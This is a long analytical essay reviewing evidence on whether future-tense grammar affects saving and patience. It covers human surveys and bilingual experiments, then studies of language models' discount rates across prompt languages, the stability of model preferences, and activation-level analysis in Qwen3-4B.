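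In the survey years Chen had used, the odds of saving were 1.5 times as high for weak-FTR speakers as for strong-FTR speakers. Adding grammar to the model improved its fit only slightly, and chance alone would produce an improvement that large about one time in ten. When the team added the next round of the survey, the odds ratio fell to 1.3, and chance would produce the improvement in fit more than one time in four. If 23 percent of strong-FTR speakers save, an odds ratio of 1.3 means about 28 percent of weak-FTR speakers do.

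The estimate mostly shrank as the data grew. The ratios here are calculated from the coefficients that Roberts and colleagues published.

| Survey years included | Odds of saving, weak-FTR relative to strong-FTR speakers |
| --- | --- |
| 1995–1998 | 1.8 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.1 |
| 1995–2009 | 1.5 |
| 1995–2014 | 1.3 |

The 95 percent interval for the last ratio runs from about 0.9 to 1.8, so the data are compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as Chen first reported.

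The result depends heavily on whether grammar is assumed to have the same effect everywhere. When Roberts and colleagues made that assumption, the ratio was only 1.2, but the link was highly significant. They prefer the model in which the effect varies, because it fits the data better. In that model, the link looks strongest in Europe and among Indo-European languages, which suggests that one region may account for much of the overall correlation.

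They also ran eight other tests on the older data, and the correlation held in six. In one, they replaced future-tense grammar with each of 192 other features of language, and only two predicted saving better. In another, they repeatedly drew samples with no two languages from the same family, and strong-FTR speakers saved less in 99 percent of them. These results surprised two of the three authors, who had expected the correlation to be spurious. But the correlation disappeared when they looked within single language families, where they had few languages to compare. Unlike the main model, none of the eight tests controlled for family, area and country at once.

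Culture can also change grammar. Roberts and colleagues mention a community of German speakers in Pennsylvania whose reluctance to make commitments about the future weakened the future tense in their dialect. They point out that this goes against Chen's pattern, since a community that avoids planning ahead would end up with a weak-FTR language.

### Asking bilinguals in either language

Researchers can test whether language itself affects patience by asking similar people the same question in different languages. Ayres, Kricheli Katz and Regev (2023), in *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior*, recruited online workers who spoke one weak-FTR language (German, Dutch or Mandarin) and one strong-FTR language (English, French, Spanish or Hindi), and randomly assigned each person to answer in one of the two. Participants made eleven choices between $3 today and a larger sum, from $3.05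 to $7, in a week. Those who answered in a strong-FTR language wanted about 50 cents more to wait.

The raw answers differ by less than 50 cents. The median participant would wait for $3.50 when asked in a weak-FTR language and $3.75 when asked in a strong-FTR one. The 50-cent estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for how well people knew the language of the question. People with better test scores were more patient, and people asked in a strong-FTR language had higher scores on average, so the adjustment widens the gap. In a version of the model where the effect can depend on which language a person knows better, the estimate for someone equally good at both was 28 cents, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

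The final analysis includes only 565 of the 6,189 people who started. Many quit, and most of those who finished failed at least one of the two language tests. The quitting matters more because its rate differed between the groups. Of those assigned a weak-FTR language, 35 percent left before answering the payment questions, compared with 30 percent of the others, so the remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. However, Ayres and colleagues found few measurable differences between the remaining groups, and leaving out one language at a time didn't change the result much.

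In a second experiment, 598 bilinguals chose whether to start with an enjoyable task or a tiring one. Of those asked in a strong-FTR language, 67 percent chose the enjoyable task first, compared with 60 percent of those asked in a weak-FTR language. These figures include only each person's first choice. Participants later chose again in their other language, and a comparison of each person's two choices found no significant effect of language. In an earlier manuscript, *Do Languages Generate Future-Oriented Economic Behavior?* (2022), the same team mentioned a study of delayed gratification only in a footnote, which said the result was not significant.

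Ayres and colleagues' third experiment tested Chen's two mechanisms, distance and precision. On an unmarked line, 570 bilinguals indicated how far "tomorrow" is from "today", or "later" from "now". They put the future 59 percent of the way along the line in weak-FTR languages and 55 percent in strong-FTR languages. Chen's distance mechanism predicts the opposite. Answers also varied slightly less in strong-FTR languages, which the researchers take as support for the precision mechanism. This evidence is indirect, since people who all have a vague idea of "later" could still mark the same spot.

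The 2022 manuscript gives the same two averages with the languages swapped, and concludes that the future feels *more* distant in strong-FTR languages. The published version probably corrects the labels. If the manuscript's labels were right, both conclusions about mechanisms would be reversed.

Keller and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which Pérez and Tavits interviewed Estonian-Russian bilinguals in one of their two languages, chosen at random. On an environmental issue, people interviewed in Estonian (weak-FTR) gave more future-oriented answers than those interviewed in Russian (strong-FTR).

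### Changing only the tense

Switching a question from Russian to Estonian changes every word along with the tense, and may also remind people of a different school, family or government. Experimenters can isolate the tense by staying in one language that allows both the present and the future tense for later events. Keller and colleagues cite two such laboratory experiments, one in Chinese and one in German. Some participants read about the later reward in the present tense and others in the future tense, but their choices did not differ significantly.

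One objection is that people who can always use the present tense may pay little attention to a future marker. To address this, the economist Josie Chen varied the future wording in English for nearly 600 people who spoke no other language, in *Does future time reference framing increase temporal discounting?* She found no evidence that the wording affected their patience. If she split them evenly between two wordings, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but could easily have missed a much smaller one.

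Another objection is that reading a few sentences can't imitate a lifetime of speaking a language. Keller and colleagues addressed it by measuring which tense people choose. They tested nearly 3,500 students in Hungarian, which allows both the present and the future tense for future events. The students first chose between 10,000 forints (about €25) immediately and a larger sum in two weeks. The students then built sentences beginning "At the weekend", "In summer" and "In ten years" from a set of words that included each verb in both tenses. Across four samples, those who used the present tense were not consistently more patient.

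This is strong evidence against a simple link between a person's patience and their choice of tense. It bears less on Chen's comparison between languages, because all the students grew up with the same grammar. Being required to mark the future could affect patience even if no effect appears among people who can choose whether to mark it.

Robertson and colleagues found the opposite link among English and Dutch speakers: those who used the future tense more discounted the future less. A likely reason is that "will" expresses confidence as well as time. *Not When But Whether* (2023) reports that future tenses in English and Dutch express high certainty and don't indicate that an event is far away. If so, having to use them should make a later payment sound more reliable and people more patient.

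The paper suggests that another part of grammar could explain why strong-FTR speakers save less. English speakers use words of doubt such as "may" and "might" more than Dutch speakers do. If strong-FTR languages generally make people express doubt more often, their speakers may value later rewards less because those rewards seem less certain, whatever the delay. Ayres and colleagues described the later payment in confident terms, so words of doubt in their questions can't explain their result, but the language people were tested in could still have made them think of the payment as uncertain.

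The correlation between groups is therefore better established than the grammatical explanation, though its size is disputed. The experiments that found an effect changed the whole language, while those that changed only the tense found none. Ayres and colleagues always paired a weak-FTR language with a strong-FTR one, so their results can't show how much patience varies between languages of the same type. Testing people bilingual in German and Mandarin, both weak-FTR languages, in each language would measure this. If their answers also differed by 50 cents between the two, there would be little reason to attribute the difference Ayres and colleagues found to the future tense.

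## Prompt language and patience in language models

Goli and Singh presented payment choices to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages. On average, both models were slightly more patient in weak-FTR languages, which allow the present tense for future events. Chen had found the same pattern in people. Attributing the gap to grammar requires three assumptions, each of them doubtful: that the gap is larger than the ordinary differences between languages, that it follows grammar rather than something else the languages share, and that grammar can affect the models' answers.

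### The results in 22 languages

Goli and Singh took their classification from Chen. Their ten weak-FTR languages are Danish, Estonian, Finnish, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Mandarin, Norwegian and Swedish. The twelve strong-FTR languages are Arabic, Bengali, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese.

GPT-3.5 chose the later option 23.2 percent of the time in weak-FTR languages and 20.4 percent in strong-FTR languages. Of the two models, only GPT-4 had a usable yearly discount rate (δ). The researchers pooled its answers within each group of languages and fitted one δ to each pool.

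| GPT-4 | δ in weak-FTR languages (95% interval) | δ in strong-FTR languages (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice only | 1.715–1.948 | 1.948–2.210 |
| Reasoning before the choice | 1.206–1.367 | 1.301–1.470 |

At the midpoints of the upper row, 1,000 tokens now are worth as much as about 2,830 in a year when the prompt is in a weak-FTR language, and about 3,080 when it is in a strong-FTR language. With reasoning before the answer, these amounts fall to about 2,290 and 2,390, respectively.

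The intervals in the upper row only just touch, and those in the lower row overlap. If the errors in the two groups are independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the upper row in fewer than one in a hundred experiments, and a gap as large as the one in the lower row in about one in ten. The published intervals are probably too narrow, but even if they are right, the difference after reasoning isn't significant at the usual threshold.

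### How much depends on Malay and Russian

GPT-3.5 chose the later option 37.2 percent of the time in Malay, a language with weak future-time reference (FTR), and 6.6 percent of the time in Russian, a strong-FTR language. GPT-4 chose it 29 percent of the time in Malay and 4.9 percent in Russian. A gap of 2.8 points between two group averages is small compared with these differences between individual languages.

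Because each language contributed the same number of answers, the group averages are easy to recalculate with some languages left out. Without Malay and Russian, GPT-3.5's average is 21.6 percent over the nine remaining weak-FTR languages and 21.7 percent over the eleven remaining strong-FTR ones, so two of the 22 languages account for the whole gap. This doesn't prove that grammar has no effect, since removing the most patient language from one group and the least patient from the other was bound to shrink the gap.

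The published standard error of 0.7 points probably understates how far chance might have moved the 2.8-point gap. Goli and Singh calculated it by clustering the answers by experimental cell, meaning one combination of language, delay and interest rate. This accounts for similarity between answers within a cell, but it treats the 63 Malay cells as 63 separate pieces of evidence about weak-FTR languages. Whatever makes GPT-3.5 patient in Malay, such as an odd translation, probably affects all 63. Because grammar varies only between languages, the experiment has 22 cases, one per language, however many times the model answers.

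Their regressions contain enough information for a rough correction. The language of the prompt accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in GPT-3.5's individual choices, which means that the averages for single languages have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points within the two groups. With ten languages in one group and twelve in the other,

standard error = 8.7 × √(1/10 + 1/12) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

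This is larger than the gap, which is 2.8 points. If grammar had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur by chance nearly half the time. The weak/strong division accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation between languages.

GPT-4's intervals probably have the same problem. An interval of 1.715 to 1.948 would be right for weak-FTR languages in general only if the discount rates of the ten individual languages had a standard deviation of about 0.2. That seems too small, given that GPT-4 chose the later option six times as often in Malay as in Russian.

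The order of the languages also changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again when GPT-4 reasoned first. Goli and Singh call the disagreement between the two models concerning for anyone who wants to elicit preferences this way. Each language's grammar was the same in all three experiments, so grammar can't explain the changes in order. Malay and Russian stayed at opposite ends when both models answered without reasoning first, which suggests that something about those prompts, or about the text the models were trained on in those languages, affected both models.

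### Relatives and neighbours

The 22 languages also amount to fewer than 22 independent cases, because many of them are related. Speakers of Danish, Norwegian and Swedish can largely understand one another. Malay and Indonesian are standard forms of what was recently one language, and Finnish and Estonian are closely related. The ten weak-FTR languages belong to five families, counting German with the Scandinavian languages. The twelve strong-FTR languages also belong to five families, and eight of the twelve are Indo-European.

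Indo-European is the only family with both weak-FTR and strong-FTR languages, but all four of its weak-FTR languages are Germanic, and English is the only strong-FTR Germanic language. A difference between German and Russian could therefore come from almost anything that separates the two languages or the people who write in them.

Another reason a language model might show similar patience in related languages is that they share vocabulary. Indonesian and Malay, for example, have most of their words in common, so a model will also use in Malay what it learns from Indonesian text. If it happened to learn to give patient answers in one language, it would probably give them in both.

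The wealth of the countries where the languages are spoken divides them in much the same way as grammar does. Seven of the ten weak-FTR languages are spoken mainly in northern Europe or Japan, while the strong-FTR group includes Bengali, Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese. The match is far from perfect, since the strong-FTR group also includes English, French and Korean. Malay, the language in which both models were most patient, isn't the language of an especially rich country either. Comparing English with its four Germanic relatives, and Japanese with Korean, would be more informative than comparing the group averages. Japanese and Korean have similar grammar in most respects, but Chen puts them in different groups.

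### A question with no future verb

In English, the first option is "Receiving 1000 tokens in a month from now". "Receiving" has no tense, so the question contains no "will" or "going to", even though English is a strong-FTR language.

The prompts in the other languages probably don't use the future tense either. A natural translation would use an infinitive, such as *recevoir* in French, *erhalten* in German or *получить* in Russian. GPT translated the prompts, so it could have written a full sentence such as *vous recevrez* ("you will receive") in some languages. But if it stayed close to the English, prompts in both types of language lack a future tense, and the grammar of the question can't explain the gap.

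Chen's hypothesis concerns lifelong habits of speech, so it doesn't strictly need a future verb in the question. The equivalent for a model would be training. A model trained on millions of French sentences that mark the future might represent "in a month" as further away in French than in German. But French text also reflects the attitudes of the people who wrote it. If a model learned impatience from French text, the experiment can't show whether it did so from the verbs or from what people wrote about money.

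The trials with reasoning partly test whether future verbs make a later payment seem further off. In these trials GPT-4 wrote several sentences about the future in the language of the prompt, so in French it would have had to use future verbs that it could often have left out in German. This version of the hypothesis therefore predicts that reasoning will widen the gap in δ. Instead the gap narrowed from about 0.25 to 0.10, though the narrowing could be chance.

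### What GPT-4 wrote about

Goli and Singh had GPT translate all 13,860 explanations into English and sorted them with a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that often occur together. In strong-FTR languages, GPT-4 wrote about other uses for the money 13.8 percent more than average, about risk and uncertainty 20.9 percent less, and about urgent needs 8.3 percent less. They suggest that attitudes to risk may be the main reason for the difference in patience.

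GPT-4 mentioned urgent needs and doubts about payment more often in the languages where it was more patient. Both are reasons to choose the sooner option, so the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if these concerns explained the differences in patience. Only remarks about other uses for the money, which also favour the sooner option, were more common where GPT-4 was less patient. GPT-4 may have raised the risks in order to dismiss them ("the tokens should keep their value"), but a count of topics includes worries and reassurances alike.

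Translation may also have affected the topics. The word "chip" is among the twenty most typical words of the risk topic, although the English prompt mentions only tokens. "Token" must have become "chip" in translation, either into another language or back into English. A casino chip is worth little outside the casino, so this change could lead a model to mention uncertainty when asked to wait three years for one.

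### The price of an hour's wait

Nobody appears to have repeated the language comparison on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so the grammar result rests on two models from 2023. But later studies confirm that a prompt's language can change economic choices, sometimes by far more than Goli and Singh found.

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models act as an assistant that makes every decision for a user, who has just arrived at an appointment and can get a refund for waiting an hour. They varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, asked each question five times and estimated the refund at which each model accepts the wait half the time. They then repeated the experiment with translated prompts.

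| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

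Cedro and colleagues describe the changes as reaching two orders of magnitude, but Llama's price in Chinese is more than a thousand times its price in English, a difference of more than three orders of magnitude. Llama's price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 when the team rewrote the English prompt in the first person, gave the user's gender or named the kind of appointment.

These figures allow a rough test of the grammar hypothesis on newer models. Dutch and Chinese are weak-FTR languages, and English and French are strong-FTR ones. If weak-FTR prompts made a model more willing to wait, it should accept less money to wait when prompted in Dutch or Chinese. Pairing each weak-FTR language with each strong-FTR one for every model gives 24 comparisons, and the model accepts less in the weak-FTR language in only six. English may be a special case because most models perform best in it, but without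 English the amount is lower in the weak-FTR language in only four of twelve comparisons.

This is weaker evidence than a replication would be. The user spends the hour in a waiting room, so the price mostly reflects how unpleasant the model considers the wait, whereas waiting for a delayed payment need not be unpleasant. The 24 comparisons also reuse the same 24 prices, so they are not independent. Still, if weak-FTR grammar had a strong general link to willingness to wait, the prices should show some sign of it, and they mostly differ in the opposite direction.

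### Culture, country, competence and translation

If grammar doesn't explain the differences between languages, culture might. A model that learned German from text written by people who save a lot may continue German text as those people would. If so, its answers in each language should resemble those of the people who speak it.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes to risk by having GPT-4o and o1-mini play real respondents to lottery surveys in Hong Kong and Nanjing. The prompts gave each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city. The researchers used the choices to estimate risk aversion, r, which is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff and higher for more cautious people.

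| City | People | GPT-4o, English prompt | GPT-4o, Chinese prompt | o1-mini, English prompt | o1-mini, Chinese prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

In all four cases, the Chinese prompt moved the model further from the people it was meant to imitate. Three of the shifts are modest, and the general conclusion depends heavily on the large shift for GPT-4o in Nanjing. The Nanjing survey offered a choice between a safe lottery paying 2 or 1.60 and a risky one paying 3.85 or 0.10, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. Someone with the human average r of 0.130 takes the risky lottery once that chance reaches about 49 percent. GPT-4o's shift from an r of 0.357 to 0.951 raises the required chance from 58 to 79 percent.

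*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) reports a similar result in a quite different task, interpreting words like "this" and "that". Chinese speakers moved easily between their own viewpoint and someone else's, while English speakers found it harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed by no more than 6 percentage points between the two languages, and the models' answers consistently looked more like those of English speakers. Neither study measured patience, but both give reason to doubt that a prompt in a given language brings out the culture of its speakers.

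The model may instead infer from the language where the respondent lives. A question in Danish probably comes from Denmark, where interest rates are low and payments are dependable, and a model could take both into account. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o still became much more cautious in Chinese when Song and colleagues named the city and country in both languages. Cedro and colleagues considered whether their models inferred the cost of living from the language. They found little support for this, because French, Dutch and Chinese prompts all tended to raise the payment the models required for waiting.

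Models are also better at some languages than at others. In *XToM* (2025), a test of whether models can work out what other people know and believe, GPT-4o scored 11 percent lower in Chinese than in Japanese, although both are weak-FTR languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgments with people's and found that agreement was best in English on most datasets, but that on one dataset from China, agreement was best in Russian.

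A model that is weak in the prompt language can answer some questions at random. Random answers, like order effects, pull the share of later choices towards 50 percent, so they would make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 look more patient, since both choose the later option less than half the time. This might have happened in Malay, which has much less text online than Russian. Random answers affect the fitted δ less, because they don't move the point at which the model is indifferent. However, GPT-4's indifference point lay at the very edge of the interest rates offered.

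Difficulty processing the amounts in particular would have the opposite effect, because δ rises when the amounts carry less weight. If GPT-4 were just 7 percent less sensitive to amounts in strong-FTR languages, with the same sensitivity to delay, that would account for the whole gap between 1.83 and 2.08, the midpoints for its bare answers.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a difference is plausible. In the study, five recent models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They played in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, with all payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.01 and 1000. This scaling doesn't change the best move, but it changed the models' cooperation rates. Within every model,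 the size of the change differed between languages by a factor of about two. The largest change was for Grok 4.20 in English, where the cooperation rate varied by 85.5 percentage points.

The most cooperative language varied across the five models. A fixed property of a language, such as its grammar or its speakers' outlook, would probably shift different models in the same direction more often.

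The Arabic and Chinese translations of the prompt in Han and colleagues' experiment list the outcomes as penalties but tell the model to maximize its reward. A model that followed this instruction literally would seek the largest penalty. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five language versions as five different prompts and don't attribute the differences in results to language or culture alone. The first version of the study, *More at Stake* (Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues, 2026), went further, reporting that linguistic framing sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, or more.

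Goli and Singh wrote their prompts in English and relied on a fresh instance of GPT for each translation into the other 21 languages. Small translation errors could matter in their prompts too. For example, "in 2 months" can mean on a date two months away or at any time within two months. If a translation has the second meaning, the larger payment could arrive earlier, which makes waiting more attractive.

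### Telling the explanations apart

The effect of grammar in the prompt is easiest to isolate in German, because German allows both the present and the future tense for future events. A researcher could offer the later payment as *Du bekommst in einem Monat 1000 Token* ("you get 1000 tokens in a month") in half the trials and as *Du wirst in einem Monat 1000 Token bekommen*, with the future auxiliary *werden*, in the other half. The language, implied country and training text would be the same in both. The experiments on people that changed only the tense found no effect, but a model could respond differently.

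To detect a change of 2.8 percentage points four times out of five, the researcher would need about 3,400 answers to each version, or 54 runs through the 63 questions. This would cost little with a current model. A higher δ with *werden* would still be ambiguous, because the word can also express a guess, as in *er wird zu Hause sein* ("he's probably at home"). Stating in both versions that the payment is guaranteed would help remove this ambiguity.

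Other changes to the prompt would test the remaining explanations.

| Explanation | Change to the prompt | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implied country | Ask in Dutch and in French, each time about a person in Belgium and a person in a country without either language | Answers follow the country and not the language |
| Competence | State an interest rate, so that each question has a right answer | Languages with more errors account for the gap |
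| Translation | Use five independent human translations per language | Answers vary as much between translations as between languages |
| Absorbed culture | Keep the country, the stated interest rate and the quality of translation equal | The remaining differences match the measured patience of each language's speakers |

None of these tests examines whether a model picks up its patience from the grammar of its training text. To find out, researchers would have to train two small models on the same German texts, after rewriting one copy so that every sentence about the future uses *werden*. The stories, the advice about money and the writers' attitudes would be the same in both copies. If the model trained on the rewritten copy discounted later payments more steeply than the other model, grammar would be the likely reason.

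## Evidence for a stable time preference

A language model could have a stable time preference even if it chooses to wait more often in Malay than in Russian. People's measured discount rates also depend on the question, but psychologists still treat discounting as a trait because people who appear patient in one session tend to appear patient in the next. Some researchers report similar regularity in language models' answers and internal activity.

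### Four tests

| A stable preference requires | Test on a language model |
| --- | --- |
| The same answer to equivalent questions | Restate $100 as 10,000 cents, swap the options or reword the question, and compare the fitted rates |
| The same answer on repetition | Ask again in fresh conversations |
| Correct predictions in new tasks | Fit a rate to one set of choices and use it to forecast choices in a different kind of task |
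| Change only when relevant facts change | State a high interest rate, which should make the model take the money sooner, then mention the weather, which shouldn't matter |

A model passes the repetition test almost automatically, because its parameters stay the same until the developer replaces it, and at temperature zero it gives practically the same answer to the same prompt every time. A model that ignores a stated interest rate fails the test of relevant facts, however consistent its answers are.

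### How stable people are

Psychologists measure stability by testing the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. The correlation is close to 1 if people keep their places relative to one another, and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* reports that Kirby found correlations of 0.77 over five weeks and 0.71 over a year. According to the review *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, the one-year figure is as good as those for personality traits.

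Other studies found less stability. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 between three sessions. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports a correlation of 0.51 for 97 people who filled in Kirby's questionnaire twice. They also answered questions in two other formats, and within the first phase the scores on any two formats correlated at 0.57 to 0.76. People's ranking therefore changed no more between formats than it did over time.

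These correlations do not change with a shift that everyone shares. If a price list doubled every person's discount rate compared with a matching task, the ranking of people would stay the same. People can therefore be stable in this sense even though their rates depend on the format.

The closest equivalent for language models is to treat each model as one respondent and check whether the models keep their ranking when the prompt changes. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' results, Qwen3-4B discounted more steeply than Qwen3-8B on the questionnaire but less steeply when measured by flip points, although Qwen3-8B's figure came from only eight items.

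### The strongest case for stability

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have coherent values, and that larger models have more coherent ones. They gave 23 models pairs of written outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which outcome the model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the following formula matched the models' choices as well as possible:

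P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in value into a probability.

The formula fits well only if a model's choices are consistent. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. Choosing at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent. The fitted values also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 percent of the time.

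In a separate experiment, the models chose between $1000 now and an amount between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, Mazeika and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices and read off the indifference point. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the present values implied by these points. The hyperbola followed GPT-4o's values closely, while the exponential fitted poorly. As model size increased, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse.

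GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that it weighed amounts against delays. They follow a curve that one parameter summarises over five years of delays. A model that picked options by position, or ignored the amounts as GPT-3.5 did, would not produce such a curve. A person with results this orderly would be considered unusually consistent.

Mazeika and colleagues also take hyperbolic discounting as a sign that the models place considerable weight on the future. That doesn't follow, because the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how steep it is. A hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.02 values a reward five years away at under 3 percent of its amount, while an exponential chooser with a δ of 20 percent values it at 40 percent.

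### From a smooth curve to a preference

GPT-4o's curve came from one kind of question. A model could discount with a k of 0.002 when it answers as a survey participant and 0.02 when it advises a user. Each prompt alone would produce a perfect hyperbola, but $1,000 now would be worth as much as $1,730 in a year under the first and $8,300 under the second. A smooth curve shows that the model treats different delays consistently within a prompt, but a stable time preference also requires consistency across prompts.

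Even the shape of the discount curve may not be the same across models. The 2025 preprint on framing effects found exponential discounting in the models it tested. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend they found with model size applies only to the remaining models.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results hold when the task changes. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

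A discount rate is also an exchange rate between money now and money later. If $1,000 now were worth $1,500 in a year in one context and 2.47 times as much ($3,705) in another, the annual discount rate would rise from 50 to 270 percent. The real change could be smaller, because the study didn't include delayed payments and two sums of money are more alike than a human life and a computer chip.

A good reply to this criticism is that some of the 2.47 would appear even if context had no effect, because the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest. Trhlik and colleagues compared context with harmless rewording in their experiment on country rankings. For one model, context made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons and rewording in 10 percent. But that experiment doesn't show how much of the change in exchange rates is noise.

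The other reply is that a writer with fixed views also writes differently for Reddit than for a teacher. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. Both matter to anyone who relies on the model's decisions, but only a change in preferences would be evidence against a stable time preference.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. To test whether the preferences extend to new cases, they took 100 of the *Utility Engineering* statements and wrote six variations of each, three less desirable than the original and three more desirable. Models chose between each of the seven versions and the same 30 other statements. They should never choose a more desirable version less often, just as raising a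 later payment from $1500 to $1750 should never make a model less willing to wait for it.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 percent of the seven-point curves never fell. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share, 80.1 percent, when it reasoned before answering. But when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time.

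The models' preferences mostly go in the right direction, even though 59.5 percent of curves passed, because one small dip makes a whole curve fail. A curve has six steps, and if each step independently had a 92 percent chance of going the right way, about 60 percent of curves would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a version's place in the order helped to predict choices they had held back.

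The dips still matter for a discount rate because a fitted curve smooths them out. The trials used temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain them, and the models were probably reacting to the wording of particular versions. Mráz and Shenk mention similar dips in Qwen3-32B's choices about money, where a larger later amount sometimes made the model less willing to wait.

Studies of risk have found the same mixture of sensible and unstable choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between making coherent choices about economic content and ignoring irrelevant features. A co-author's summary on the blog Economist Writing Every Day reports that twelve models rejected clearly worse options, but that their risk preferences changed with the prompt. The odds of a model choosing one option over another also depended on which other options were offered.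 According to the paper, the main failures are not fixed properties of the base model, so better training might reduce them.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It treats the model's parameters as a stable centre, around which context and the model's reasoning shape each answer. This view fits the finding that broad rankings stay stable while exchange rates change. But it would also fit almost any other result, because any change could be attributed to context. It would be more useful if it predicted how far a new context would move a model's discount rate.

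### Patience in a job search

A stable discount rate should carry over to tasks that don't look like a discounting questionnaire. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated language models' patience from a job search task in the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*. In the task, an unemployed worker gets a benefit and one job offer each day, and faces a stated daily chance of dying. Taking a job ends the search and fixes the wage for life.

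Patient workers hold out for a better wage. Leaving out the risk of death, the lowest wage R worth accepting satisfies

R = b + β/(1 − β) × (average amount by which an offer exceeds R, counting lower offers as zero)

where β is the value today of a dollar tomorrow. The researchers find the wage at which a model starts to accept offers and solve for β.

Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and every offer is equally likely to be $150 or $250. At an R of $150, the average excess is $50, so the equation holds when β is 0.5. By this method, a worker who takes the $150 job values tomorrow's dollar at 50 cents or less. But a person might take that job simply because it pays more than the benefit.

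The larger models usually had a clear threshold, and Google's Gemma 3 had one nearly every time. But the average β was between 0.2 and 0.8. Even with a daily β of 0.8, a dollar received in 30 days is worth about a tenth of a cent today. With the k of 0.0025 from Qwen3-4B's questionnaire, it is worth 93 cents. The two studies used different models, but the gap is far too large for that alone to explain it.

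Estimates for the same model and prompt also varied, usually with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. If the models' averages are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, two estimates for the same model would correlate at only about 0.3, well below the human figures.

Cook and colleagues then described the same problem as the sale of an asset that pays a dividend. In their regression, Mistral Small 3.1 had a β of about 0.18 in the asset sale and 0.64 in the job search, while Microsoft's Phi 4 had 0.58 in the asset sale and 0.20 in the job search. Mistral's model was therefore the more patient of the two in the job search but the less patient in the asset sale. The researchers suggest that models recognised the job search from economics texts and used what they had learned about it.

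β probably does not measure patience here. The job-search prompt tells the model to maximize its lifetime income, which leaves no reason to discount future income except the risk of death. A low β may only mean that the model underestimated the value of waiting.

The response to the risk of death supports this. A higher risk makes waiting less worthwhile, so a worker should accept a lower wage. In seven of eight models, the risk had no significant effect, and in OLMo 2 it raised the lowest wage accepted. A worker who really valued tomorrow's dollar at 50 cents would also barely respond to a small risk of death, but would be disobeying the instruction.

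### Directions inside the model

A model's activations could show that its choices have a common source even when its answers vary. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for that source in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They used activation patching, which takes two prompts that lead to different choices, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the choice shifts. They also trained simple classifiers to read the preference from each layer, and estimated each component's influence mathematically.

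The methods identified the same layers, 17 to 35 of the model's 36, and layer 24 had an especially strong effect. The team also built a direction separating long-term from short-term answers and added it to the activations. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of the long-term completion by about 3.4, from roughly 1.2:1 to 4:1. Adding the direction slightly more strongly made the model's writing worse.

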